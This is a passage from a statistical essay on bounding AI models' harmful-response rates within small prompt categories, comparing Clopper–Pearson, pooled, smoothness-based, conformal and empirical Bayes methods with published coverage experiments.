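Without a limit on how far the two groups differ, this only bounds the category's rate at 31%, the figure calculated earlier for any group with a 1/21 share. A sharper calculation from the pooled count treats both failures as if they had occurred in the category and gives 28%, the Clopper–Pearson bound for 2 failures in 20. Both bounds are looser than the direct bound of 13.9% because the pooled count doesn't show that neither failure was in the category.

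Now suppose that the category's harm rate exceeds that of the outside prompts by at most D. The pooled rate is then at most (20/21)D below the category's rate, so

π(G) ≤ 1.5% + 0.95 × D

| Largest assumed difference D | Upper bound on the category's harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.5% |
| 1 point | 2.4% |
| 5 points | 6.3% |
| 10 points | 11.0% |
| 13 points | 13.9% |
| 20 points | 20.5% |

The pooled bound is tighter than the direct bound only if D is below about 13 percentage points. With D at 1 point, the pooled bound is 2.4%. Getting a direct bound that low would take about 120 prompts from the category with no harmful responses.

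A limit on the difference may be hard to judge when harm rates are low. If the outside rate is 0.5%, a D of 5 percentage points allows the category's rate to be 11 times as high. Evaluators may find it easier to assume that the category's rate is at most R times the outside rate. The pooled data then give an upper bound of 31% × R/(R + 20), which is 2.8% for R = 2 and 10.4% for R = 10. This bound is below 13.9% when R is less than about 16.

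The evaluators have to choose between the direct and the pooled bound before they see the labels, because reporting whichever is lower can raise the error probability to 10%. They can instead report the lower one if they allow each bound an error probability of only 2.5%, which raises the direct bound to 16.8% and the pooled one to 1.7% + 0.95 × D.

### Unequal harm rates and the binomial formula

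The figure of 1.5% comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which assumes that every test has the same probability of failure. This holds if the evaluators drew all 420 prompts at random from one population. If they instead chose to test 20 prompts from the category and 400 from outside it, the two groups can have different failure probabilities, and the formula needs another justification.

Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved that, for a given average probability, the number of successes varies most when every trial has the same probability. Unequal failure rates therefore make a misleadingly low failure count less likely. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state the exact condition. If n independent tests have an average failure rate of p, the probability of k or fewer failures is at most the binomial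 probability when k is no higher than np − 1. At a rate of 1.5%, 420 tests produce 6.3 failures on average, so the condition holds for k = 2.

If all 420 prompts have a harm rate of 1.5%, the probability of two or fewer failures is 5%. If prompts outside the category never fail and those inside it fail at a rate of 31%, the pooled rate is the same, but the probability falls to 2.7%. The formula is therefore conservative when failures are concentrated in the category, which is the case that most worries a safety team.

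Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, show that the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is valid for an average of unequal rates unless exactly n − 1 of the n tests fail. In that case, their correction raises the limit very slightly, to 1 − 0.05/n. Even without the correction, coverage never falls below about 94.9%. They also list several earlier papers that overlooked the problem. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a formula for the tightest valid upper limit that rises with the number of failures, at any confidence level. For rare harms, this is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit.

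The result also allows a bound for a single untested prompt, the target. Suppose 100 tested prompts near the target are all clean. Their harm rates may differ, but the average of these rates is below 3.0% with 95% confidence. If the evaluators can assume that the target's rate exceeds this average by at most 2 percentage points, then the target's rate is below 5.0% with the same confidence. Barber's impossibility result does not apply under this assumption.

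### From a single difference to a smoothness bound

A single D treats all outside prompts alike, although some are much closer to the category than others. A smoothness bound makes the permitted difference depend on distance:

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ C × distance(x, x′)

The constant C is the largest permitted change in harm rate per unit of distance. If the target is a single prompt, the bias is at most C times the tested prompts' weighted average distance from that prompt. For a category, each outside prompt has its own D, equal to C times its average distance from the category's prompts. Prompts drawn at random from inside the category add no bias.

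Increasing the bandwidth gives more prompts substantial weight, which reduces the noise but raises the average distance. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, work out the best compromise. Their method has four steps, given here for a single target prompt.

1. Estimate the variance of the outcomes near the target.
2. For each candidate bandwidth, compute the weights, the worst-case bias and the standard error of the weighted average.
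3. Choose the bandwidth that gives the shortest interval. The worst-case bias does not depend on the observed labels, and the standard error depends on them only through the variance estimate, so this choice does not favour a low harm rate.
4. Report the interval, widened to allow for the worst-case bias.

For an upper limit, the last step is simple:

upper bound = estimate + worst-case bias + 1.645 × standard error

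A two-sided interval needs slightly less than the full bias on each side, because the estimate can't be too high and too low at the same time. The interval is

estimate ± cv(t) × standard error

where t is the worst-case bias divided by the standard error, and cv(t) is the 95% quantile of |Z + t| for a standard normal variable Z. Without bias, cv is the familiar 1.96. It rises to 2.65 if the bias can be as large as the standard error.

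The method's normal approximation is unreliable with only two failures, so this example uses a larger evaluation. Suppose evaluators test 200 prompts from a category and 1,000 from outside it, harm rates are around 10%, and the two groups' rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. All figures except the weight are in percentage points.

| Share of weight on outside prompts | Worst-case bias | Standard error | Half-width of the valid interval |
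|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 83% (equal weights) | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The best choice puts about 60% of the weight on prompts outside the category. This narrows the interval as much as doubling the number of category prompts would. Weighting all 1,200 prompts equally and ignoring the bias would give a half-width of only 1.7 points, but in the worst case that interval would contain the category's true harm rate only 51% of the time.

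Under a smoothness bound of this kind in one dimension, the best weights are triangular, falling in a straight line from 1 at the target to 0 at the bandwidth. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) also considers bounds on curvature, which allow a steady trend but limit how fast its slope can change. If the analyst fits a local straight line and chooses the bandwidth to minimise the worst-case mean squared error, the bias is at most half the standard error in large samples. The analyst then only has to replace 1.96 with 2.18 in the usual 95% interval.

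Two other common methods don't require the analyst to state a smoothness constant. Undersmoothing uses a bandwidth small enough that the analyst can neglect the bias, and bias correction subtracts an estimate of the bias. Armstrong and Kolesár show that undersmoothing implicitly assumes a particular constant at each sample size, and that stating this constant gives a shorter interval with the same coverage. Their intervals are about 30% shorter than bias-corrected ones whose standard errors account for the noise in the bias estimate.

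They applied the method to a study of Head Start, an American programme for young children. The original analysis compared counties on either side of a poverty cut-off and found much lower child mortality in those that had been offered help applying for the programme's funding. It ignored the possible bias of its local estimates. With a bound on curvature, the uncertainty was much larger than reported, unless the analyst made the very optimistic assumption that the relationship between poverty and mortality was almost linear.

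### When there are few failures

Armstrong and Kolesár prove their results for normally distributed errors or for large samples. Data on rare harms in narrow categories meet neither condition. When 20 prompts produce no failures, the estimated variance and standard error are zero, so the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0% before any allowance for bias. If the true rate is 5%, 36% of 20-prompt evaluations will have no failures. With 2 failures in 420 prompts, the approximation gives an upper bound of 1.0%, while the exact formula gives 1.5%.

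With equal weights, evaluators can use the Clopper–Pearson bound for the noise and add the worst-case bias, as in the pooled example. Unequal weights require a different bound, because the estimate then depends on which prompts failed as well as how many.

A clean run is the simplest case. Scale the weights so that the largest is 1. *Almost Controlled* includes a lemma that covers this situation: if independent tests have μ expected failures in total, the probability of seeing none is at most e^(−μ). The expected weighted number of failures is no larger than μ, so with 95% confidence it is below 3.0. The weighted harm rate is therefore at most

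3.0 / (sum of the weights)

*Almost Controlled* (2026) uses such bounds in proofs about multiple testing, but they hold for any independent yes-or-no outcomes. With equal weights, the formula is the familiar 3/n. If the 20 category prompts have weight 1 and the 400 others have weight ½, the weights sum to 220, and a run with no harmful responses would give an upper bound of about 1.4%.

Using the effective sample size instead would give an invalid upper bound. For these weights it is 403, and 403 clean tests would give a bound of 0.74%. But if all the risk is in the category, a weighted rate just above 0.74% corresponds to a category rate of about 8%. All 420 prompts would then come out clean in 18% of evaluations, and the bound would be too low each time. The effective sample size describes the noise correctly when harm rates are similar, and the evaluators are trying to establish that they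 are.

If there are failures, we can use a more general inequality, discussed by Tang and Tang, that holds for any independent values between 0 and 1, including weighted labels. With two failures among the outside prompts, the weighted count is 1, and the upper bound on the weighted rate is 2.6%. Adding the bias gives an upper bound of 2.6% + 0.91 × D for the category. Equal weights give a smaller upper bound for every D below about 25 points. Finer similarity weights therefore do not help here, because the slightly smaller bias does not make up for the looser bound on the noise.

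For comparison, the same inequality gives 1.8% for 2 failures in 420 with equal weights. Hoeffding's simpler 1963 bound, discussed by Bancal and Sekatski, adds √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed rate. It gives 6.4% because it allows for the variance of an outcome with a 50% probability, and rare failures vary much less.

Evaluators can also avoid unequal weights by discarding 200 of the 400 outside prompts at random, without looking at the labels, and combining the rest with the 20 category prompts. An equally weighted average over these 220 prompts estimates the same quantity as the original average with weights of 1 and ½. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 1.4%, 2.1% or 2.8% if the sample contains neither, one or both of the failures, respectively. The method is exact, but the evaluators must fix the random choice in advance.

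A betting argument gives another kind of bound. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the average harm rate is at least m. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(m − Yᵢ), with the stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m). If the claim is true, the gambler's expected final wealth is at most $1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluators can reject every m at which the gambler reaches $20.

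With the largest stake, 20 clean prompts leave the gambler with 1/(1 − m)²⁰ dollars. That amount reaches $20 at m = 13.9%, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound. But a single failure would leave the gambler with nothing, so evaluators who expect some failures need a smaller stake, even though it gives a higher bound after a clean run. They must set the stake before seeing the labels. The argument extends to unequal weights if each label is multiplied by its weight, again with the largest weight scaled to 1.

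### Why the data cannot supply the smoothness bound

The same 420 results are a weak basis for estimating D, because only 20 of them come from the category. None of those 20 were failures, and the outside prompts had a failure rate of 0.5%, so the data show no sign that the category is more dangerous, but 20 labels are too few to be strong evidence that the rates are similar.

Suppose the evaluators want an interval that is valid for any D up to 10 points but becomes short when the two groups have similar results. If both groups have a harm rate of 0.5%, the category has a clean run, with no harmful responses, in 90% of evaluations, and the evaluators would like to report a bound near 1.5%. If the category's rate is 10.5% and the outside rate is still 0.5%, the category has a clean run in 11% of evaluations, and the outside results look the same as before. A rule that reports a bound below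 10.5% after every clean run would therefore be wrong at least 11% of the time.

Only labels from the category itself can show a difference. Twenty clean labels rule out only harm rates above 13.9%, so estimating D from the data, with its uncertainty included, gives the direct bound again.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved a general result of this kind. He considered two populations that produce nearly the same data but have different values of the target, and all the populations between them. A valid interval must usually contain the target value of each intermediate population, so its average length must be a substantial part of the distance between the original two values. This holds even if the true population is much smoother than the assumptions require. Low worked this out for the height of a density curve at a point and noted that the same analysis applies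 to regression.

Armstrong and Kolesár show in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* that an interval built for the worst case leaves very little room for improvement. They consider the average outcome at a point, with an assumed limit C on how fast that average changes. Even if the average is in fact constant, the one-sided worst-case interval is 95.2% efficient in large samples, compared with a valid interval designed for that case. A rule that tries to learn C from the data can therefore gain almost nothing without losing coverage somewhere. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) also notes that, within standard smoothness classes, the worst case determines the interval's length.

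Instead of assuming smoothness, an analyst may know that the curve only rises or only falls, and Low points out that intervals can adapt in that case. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) takes this approach because the smoothness constants needed for the shortest intervals are unknown in most applications. For phone tracking, the equivalent would be knowing that requests about a former partner are never more dangerous than the outside requests. D would then be zero and the bound 1.5%, but the evaluators would have to justify this ordering without using their 20 labels.

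Another way is to require coverage at most points on the curve rather than at every point, as in a result by Cai, Low and Ma (2014) that Barber describes. Such intervals can become shorter when the curve is smoother than assumed, up to twice the assumed smoothness. They are poorly suited to a narrow category, because the few points where coverage may fail could be the whole category.

### Reporting a range

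Armstrong and Kolesár recommend that analysts choose the smoothness constant from knowledge of the problem and show how the interval changes over a range of plausible values. In the running example, an analyst would publish the bound for several values of D, as in the table above.

Evaluators can also report the value of D at which their conclusion fails. The claim that the category's harm rate is below 5% holds as long as that rate exceeds the outside rate by no more than 3.7 points. The claim that it is below 2% holds only if the difference is no more than about half a point. Readers who disagree about how similar the two groups are can then see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion. They need other evidence, such as repeated runs of similar prompts, to judge which values of D are plausible.

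Even with the range, the evaluation has not measured D. If a team calculates the value of D that would support its preferred claim and then calls it reasonable, the 95% coverage has little meaning. The choice of D is more credible if the team records it, the distance measure and the weights before testing.

In *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, Genovese and Wasserman object more strongly, arguing that analysts hold smoothness assumptions loosely and can hardly check them, so the width of the resulting bands is "essentially arbitrary". They propose changing what the interval has to cover.

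### Bounding the smoothed rate instead

The simplest version of this idea is to report the pooled rate as the result. Its upper bound of 1.5% is valid for any D, because the data estimate the pooled rate directly. A bound on a similarity-weighted rate is also valid for any D if the evaluators use one of the bounds for unequal weights. Such a rate can help evaluators compare two versions of a model on the same weighted mix of prompts, or decide which region of prompts to test next.

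A pooled rate cannot support a claim about the category, since a pooled 1.5% is compatible with a category rate of 31%. A reader who sees "phone tracking and similar requests: below 1.5%" may easily take it for a bound on phone tracking. The report should state the mix of prompts behind the result and the share that belongs to the category.

Genovese and Wasserman make a more selective change. They start with a set of simple curves. If the true curve is close to this set on average but far from it at some point, the band may instead cover a simplified version of the true curve, called a surrogate. Otherwise, the band must cover the true curve. Their procedure tests simple models first and centres the band on the simplest one that the data do not reject. The band's width is within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum.

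The curves that qualify for a surrogate are smooth except for isolated spikes, and a dangerous narrow category is such a spike. Suppose phone tracking makes up 1/21 of prompts and has a harm rate of 30.5%, while all other prompts have a rate of 0.5%. The root-mean-square distance from the best constant rate is only 6.4 points across all prompts, but the distance within the category is 28.6 points. If the category made up 0.1% of prompts and the harm rates stayed the same, the root-mean-square distance would fall below 1 point. In many applications an analyst can ignore a spike as an accidental feature, but a safety team may be running the evaluation to find it.

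Zhang and colleagues face the same choice of target when evaluating language models. Their method, LACE, estimates how a model's accuracy varies with a chosen property of the questions, such as difficulty. It combines a few reliable labels with easily obtained signals, such as a judge model's scores, which are available for every question. On eight benchmarks with 500 questions each, LACE reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using the reliable labels alone.

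That figure measures the distance from a kernel-smoothed accuracy curve computed with all 500 labels, so it does not include smoothing bias. Zhang and colleagues state that a profile based on semantic similarity "also defines an alternative estimand", meaning that it estimates a different quantity. They suggest fixing a projection onto a few dimensions in advance, and their theory does not cover smoothing in the original high-dimensional embedding space.

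LACE can also work entirely inside a category, where it has no smoothing bias. Evaluators would write many more phone-tracking prompts, have a judge model score all the responses, and get reliable labels for only some of them. If the judge's scores explain half of the variation in the labels and one response in ten has a reliable label, each label gives as much information in large samples as about 1.8 labels would without the scores. But LACE uses the labels to estimate how much weight to give the scores. If all 20 labels are harmless, the labels don't vary, so LACE gives the scores no weight and returns an estimate of zero. The evaluators would still need the direct bound of 13.9%.

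## Coverage experiments: how the intervals behave inside subgroups

Many commonly used intervals have no proof of validity, and the localised methods have only weak guarantees inside a narrow category, so researchers test them in simulations. They choose the true distribution, generate many datasets from it, compute an interval from each and measure the coverage.

### Binomial intervals from small samples

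The most common interval for a harm rate is the normal approximation, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples are nearly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets for each rate and size. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

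Coverage is much worse for rare harms, which barely affect that average because only 5% of the simulated rates are below 5%. Suppose the harm rate is 1% and evaluators test 100 prompts. In 37% of evaluations, every response is harmless, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore only 63%. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed labels. It has the same defect because resampling 100 harmless labels always gives 100 harmless labels.

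Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p. Both intervals had close to 95% coverage even in small samples. For the Bayesian interval, this follows from the design of the experiment, because average coverage is exactly 95% at any sample size when the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior.

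Arawjo used a stricter test that measures coverage separately at each of 12 fixed rates from 2% to 98%. The test used samples of up to 100 items and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's average as the true rate. The table gives the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals.

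| Interval | Average, simulated data | Worst combination, simulated data | Average, real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Bayesian | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The Jeffreys interval is also Bayesian, but its prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Only the Clopper–Pearson interval had at least 95% coverage in every combination, as it is proven to do.

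Two-sided coverage counts an interval that lies entirely above the true rate the same as one that lies entirely below it. With a uniform prior, 10 prompts and a true harm rate of 2%, a single failure raises the lower limit of the Bayesian interval to 2.3%, so the interval misses the true rate. Coverage is only 82%, but the misses overstate the harm rate. The normal approximation understates it when it gives an upper limit of 0% after a run with no failures.

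Both studies favor the Wilson interval over Clopper–Pearson, which they describe as too wide. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider on average. The Wilson interval is reasonable for a benchmark score but less suitable for a safety claim, which depends only on the upper limit. The next table shows the one-sided 95% upper bounds these methods give for the 20 clean phone-tracking prompts. The last column gives the probability of a clean run when the true rate is just above the bound, which is the probability that the bound is too low.

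| Method | Upper bound after 20 clean prompts | Chance of a clean run just above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Jeffreys | 9.0% | 15% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 13.9% | 5.0% |

As the first section showed, no valid bound can be below 13.9%. The other methods give lower bounds because they are designed to have the right coverage on average over many rates. An evaluator who switches from Clopper–Pearson to Wilson lowers the published bound by 2 percentage points without any new evidence about the model.

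Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage of text. In small samples, neither the normal approximation nor its standard correction for clusters had the right coverage. Safety prompts written from a common template pose the same problem.

They advise evaluators to analyse each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, because results from different sub-tasks don't come from one distribution. This leaves some categories with very little data. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid even for two prompts with no harmful responses, but the upper bound on the harm rate is then 78%.

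### Localised intervals with one input variable

Hore and Barber compared the three similarity-weighted methods: the basic local quantile, Guan's recalibrated version and their own randomly localised version. The target for all three was to cover the next outcome 90% of the time. They ran 50 trials, each with 2,000 calibration points and 2,000 test points.

A method can appear to have good local coverage because its intervals are too wide everywhere. To prevent this, Hore and Barber added a random adjustment that gives the recalibrated and randomised versions exactly 90% marginal coverage. They adjusted the basic version in a similar way, but it has no marginal guarantee, and its coverage was above 90% at some bandwidths and below at others.

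The first simulations had a single input variable and noise that varied with it. All three methods gave wider intervals where the noise was larger when the bandwidth was narrow, but intervals of nearly the same width everywhere when it was wide. Even with a narrow bandwidth, coverage was too high at the extremes of the input, where data were scarce. The recalibrated version overcovered more there than the randomised one.

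### From 1 to 50 dimensions

Hore and Barber then increased the number of input variables from 1 to 50. They split the population in half, with one half inside a ball around the centre and the other outside it, and measured coverage in each half.

With the same bandwidth in every dimension, the randomised version covered both halves about equally well in all but the lowest dimensions, while the recalibrated version was very uneven. The even coverage is less impressive than it looks because, at this bandwidth, a target in 50 dimensions has so few neighbours that it usually carries more than 10% of the total weight, which is too much for a finite 90% threshold. If the target carried all the weight, the adjusted method would return the whole range of outcomes 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Coverage would then be 90% in every group, but the intervals would be uninformative.

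Hore and Barber therefore ran a second comparison, choosing bandwidths that kept the effective sample size at 50. Except in the lowest dimensions, coverage in the two halves was about 1 percentage point from the target for the randomised version and about 3 points for the recalibrated version. The basic version mostly had coverage above 90%.

This comparison also becomes easier as the number of dimensions grows. The noise at each point depends on a sum with one term per variable, and with 50 variables the differences between points largely average out. Ordinary split conformal prediction, which uses one threshold for all points, would already come within about 1 percentage point of the target in both halves. So in 50 dimensions the randomised version gains little or nothing from localisation, and the recalibrated version does worse than the ordinary method.

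Results for groups that each contain half of the population are also weak evidence about narrow categories. Each half had about 1,000 calibration points, compared with 20 for phone tracking.

### Smaller groups

In another experiment, Hore and Barber used much smaller groups. They divided the range of each of three variables into six intervals, which gave 216 cells with about 0.5% of the population each. With 3,000 calibration points, the average cell had about 14, fewer than the phone-tracking category has. Coverage in the cells clustered around 90% for both the randomised and recalibrated versions, but in higher dimensions it varied more for the recalibrated version.

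This is the closest of Hore and Barber's experiments to the problem of a narrow category, but they plot the distribution of coverage over the cells without giving a figure for the worst one, which a safety team would most want to know. Sampling error also widens the plotted distribution. Over 30 repetitions with 5,000 test points each, a cell has about 700 test outcomes, so its measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points even if its true coverage is exactly 90%.

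The second feature matters more. The noise in these simulations changes gradually from one cell to the next, so neighbouring cells are similar by construction. The experiment shows that borrowing works reasonably well when a smoothness bound holds, but it includes no cell whose outcomes differ sharply from its neighbours', as they would if safety training had missed one kind of request.

### Abalones

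Hore and Barber also used real data on 4,177 abalones, a type of shellfish. The task was to predict the number of rings in an abalone's shell, which indicates its age, from its sex and physical measurements. They divided the animals equally into training, calibration and test sets, and repeated this with 50 random splits and three kinds of predictor.

The basic version again missed 90% marginal coverage, with too little coverage at small bandwidths and too much at large ones. The randomised version had about the same coverage for males, females and infants. The theory guarantees this result because the similarity weight was zero for any two animals from different groups, so the method never used data from one group to set intervals for another. The recalibrated version's coverage was very uneven across the groups with some predictors.

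Length is a better test because the method does share information between animals of slightly different lengths. Hore and Barber measured coverage in a sliding window that always contained 5% of the population. At the smallest bandwidth, the randomised version's coverage stayed close to 90% at all lengths, while the recalibrated version clearly overcovered at some lengths and undercovered at others.

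Phone tracking makes up a similar share of the running example, 1 in 21 prompts, but that is 20 prompts, while a 5% window contains about 70 calibration animals. Rings and length are also closely related to growth, so there is better reason to expect similar prediction errors for animals of similar size than similar harm rates for prompts with similar embeddings.

### Groups named in advance

The regression method of Gibbs and colleagues guarantees coverage for every group the analyst names. In one simulation with a single input variable, they named every interval with endpoints at multiples of 0.5 between 0 and 5. Ordinary split conformal prediction had the target coverage of 90% overall but not within the intervals they examined, while the randomised version of their method had 90% coverage in each one.

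A second simulation compared this method with the plain quantile regression that Jung and colleagues proposed for overlapping groups. The groups were halves of the population, defined by whether each variable was positive. For each of 100 calibration sets, Gibbs and colleagues measured overall coverage on 1,000 test points. Coverage under plain quantile regression could fall far below 90%, even with samples they consider large. The regression overfits the calibration data when there are many groups, and including the new point in the fit corrects for this.

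Hore and Barber compared the regression method, using four or eight equal bins, with the randomised local method, using two bandwidths, on their one-variable data. Coverage was close to 90% across the whole range with eight bins or the smaller bandwidth, and fluctuated more with four bins or the larger bandwidth. The outermost of the eight bins contains only about 2.4% of the population, but that is still 48 of the 2,000 calibration points.

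Neither approach is clearly better on these data, and both need enough nearby points. The regression works better for a category that is unlike its neighbours, provided the analyst can name that category in advance.

### Language-model answers by difficulty

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès applied conditional conformal methods to language models in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024). Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use the same regression approach to select from several sampled answers. A second model, the verifier, scores each answer, and the method keeps those that pass a threshold, aiming to include at least one correct answer with a stated probability.

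Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), a method from Ye and colleagues, sets the threshold for each question based on its features, such as the verifier's average score for its sampled answers, instead of using one threshold for all questions. A variant, CFC-PAC, uses a looser threshold, which keeps more answers, to allow for the error from having only one calibration set.

The experiments tested the methods on simulated data, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and image captions (Flickr8k). The table gives coverage in the worst-covered group of questions. The "learned threshold" also varies with the question but lacks the conformal correction.

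| Data | Groups | Target | Single threshold | Learned threshold | CFC | CFC-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K | 5 | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| TriviaQA | 2 | 70% | 49.3% | 68.7% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| Flickr8k | 5 | 97% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

The single threshold's average coverage was within 1.5 percentage points of the target in all four tests, so an evaluator who checked only the overall figure would have missed the failures in individual groups. On GSM8K, for example, it covered 95.1% of all questions but only 79.9% of those in the worst group.

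On the simulated data, CFC's worst-group coverage of 88.7% is about what we would expect if true coverage were exactly 90% in every group. With 10 groups of roughly 1,000 test questions each, sampling error alone would typically put the lowest measured coverage near 88.5%. On GSM8K, coverage in the worst group remained more than 6 percentage points below the target.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary with difficulty. On simulated data, the learned threshold alone accounts for 27 of the 31 points gained, though they attribute the gains to the conformal correction as well. On GSM8K the learned threshold matches CFC, and on TriviaQA and Flickr8k it does better than CFC but not as well as CFC-PAC.

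The choice of features had a large effect on CFC's worst-group coverage. Ye and colleagues tried three sets of features on TriviaQA at the 70% target. With a feature that measures how much the sampled answers disagree, coverage was 45.1%, lower than with a single threshold. The other two sets gave 56.5% and 62.8%, and the main results use the best set. An evaluator who picks a similarity measure for prompts faces the same risk, and needs enough labels from the category to compare measures.

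All of these groups are broad and defined by the same difficulty measures that the method uses to set its thresholds. The tests therefore do not show how well the method would cover a narrow group defined by something else, such as the topic of a request.

### Covering a response and covering a rate

The experiments with localised and conditional methods all measure how often a set contains the next outcome, or at least one correct answer. Good results on these tests do not imply that a similarity-weighted bound on a harm rate has good coverage.

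Suppose phone-tracking requests have a harm rate of 5%, and the 400 similar prompts have a rate of 0.5%. An analyst gives all 420 prompts equal weight. The local quantile method predicts a harmless response if at most 20 prompts fail. On average, only 3 fail, so the method almost always makes this prediction, which is correct for 95% of phone-tracking requests. The method would therefore pass a coverage experiment with a 95% target.

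Suppose the analyst uses the same 420 labels to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the pooled harm rate and reports it as a bound for phone tracking. The bound reaches 5% only if at least 14 prompts fail, which happens in fewer than one evaluation in 100,000. The bound therefore almost never covers the category's harm rate, even though the data and weights are the same.

A test of harm-rate bounds also needs many more repetitions. Hore and Barber could check 2,000 outcomes in each trial, but a bound on one category's rate gives only one result per trial, right or wrong. After 50 trials, the measured coverage of a 95% bound has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With Arawjo's 2,000 repetitions, it is about half a point. The researchers must also know the category's true rate, so they must either set it in a simulation or have many more labels from the category than they give to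 the method.

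## Benchmark resampling: borrowing data from related categories

To test a bound on a category's harm rate, researchers need a category whose true rate they know. A large benchmark with a label for every question comes close to this, so researchers treat the full benchmark as the population.

1. Compute each category's rate on all of its questions and treat it as the true rate.
2. Draw a small random sample from the benchmark.
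3. Estimate every category's rate from the sample, with and without data from other categories.
4. Compare the estimates and intervals with the rates from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

In this design, the similarity between categories comes from the benchmark data rather than from the researchers' choices. Real categories can differ sharply from their neighbours, unlike those in the simulations with gradually changing noise. The drawback is that the test treats the full-data rate as the true rate, though it is only an estimate. If a category has 50 questions and a model answers half correctly, the full-data rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points as an estimate for all questions of that kind.

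### Empirical Bayes shrinkage

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used resampling to test empirical Bayes shrinkage. For each category, the method combines the direct estimate Z, which is the rate in the category's own sample, with a prediction f from a regression fitted to other categories:

estimate = w × Z + (1 − w) × f, where w = A / (A + s²)

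Here s² is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and A is the average squared difference between the categories' true rates and their predictions. The analyst estimates A from all categories by taking the average squared gap between Z and f and subtracting the part due to sampling noise. If the result is negative, the analyst sets A to zero.

Suppose a model fails on 10 of 25 prompts in a category, and the regression predicts a failure rate of 20%. The sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6/25, or 0.0096. If predictions are typically wrong by 8 percentage points, the variance of the prediction error is 0.08², or 0.0064. The observed rate then gets a weight of 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0096), or 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%. With 100 failures in 250 prompts, the weight rises to 0.87 and the estimate to 37%.

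Similarity-weighted averages also trade noise against bias, but they require the analyst to assume a limit on how far harm rates differ between categories. Empirical Bayes estimates the typical difference from the data, which is possible with dozens of categories. It can't estimate how far one particular category differs any better than that category's own labels allow.

### Results on question-answering benchmarks

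Fogliato and colleagues tested four small open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, each with between 40 and more than 200 subgroups, mostly topics or tasks. Four benchmarks had no subgroups of their own, so the researchers formed them by clustering text embeddings. They drew 1,000 small samples from each benchmark, with some subgroups contributing only about 10 questions to a sample.

On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% below that of the direct estimates and 20% below that of the regression alone. Because the mean squared error of a direct estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, a direct estimate would need about 43% more questions to achieve the same 30% reduction. The empirical Bayes estimate stayed close to the regression in categories with 15 questions or fewer, where the regression was usually more accurate than the direct estimate,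 and close to the direct estimate in larger categories.

In a separate experiment, every category had the same number of sampled questions. The table gives the median across benchmarks of the mean squared error relative to the direct estimate.

| Questions per category | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 20 questions per category, the size of the phone-tracking sample, borrowing reduced the error by 16%, about as much as adding 4 questions per category would. Borrowing increased the error on BIG-bench tasks with free-text answers, where most categories were large. The direct estimates there had a mean squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for empirical Bayes and 0.0195 for the regression.

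The empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. Their coverage, averaged over the categories, was at least 90% on most benchmarks, against a stated level of 95%. The direct intervals, which used the Wilson method, consistently reached 95%.

### Similarity contributed little

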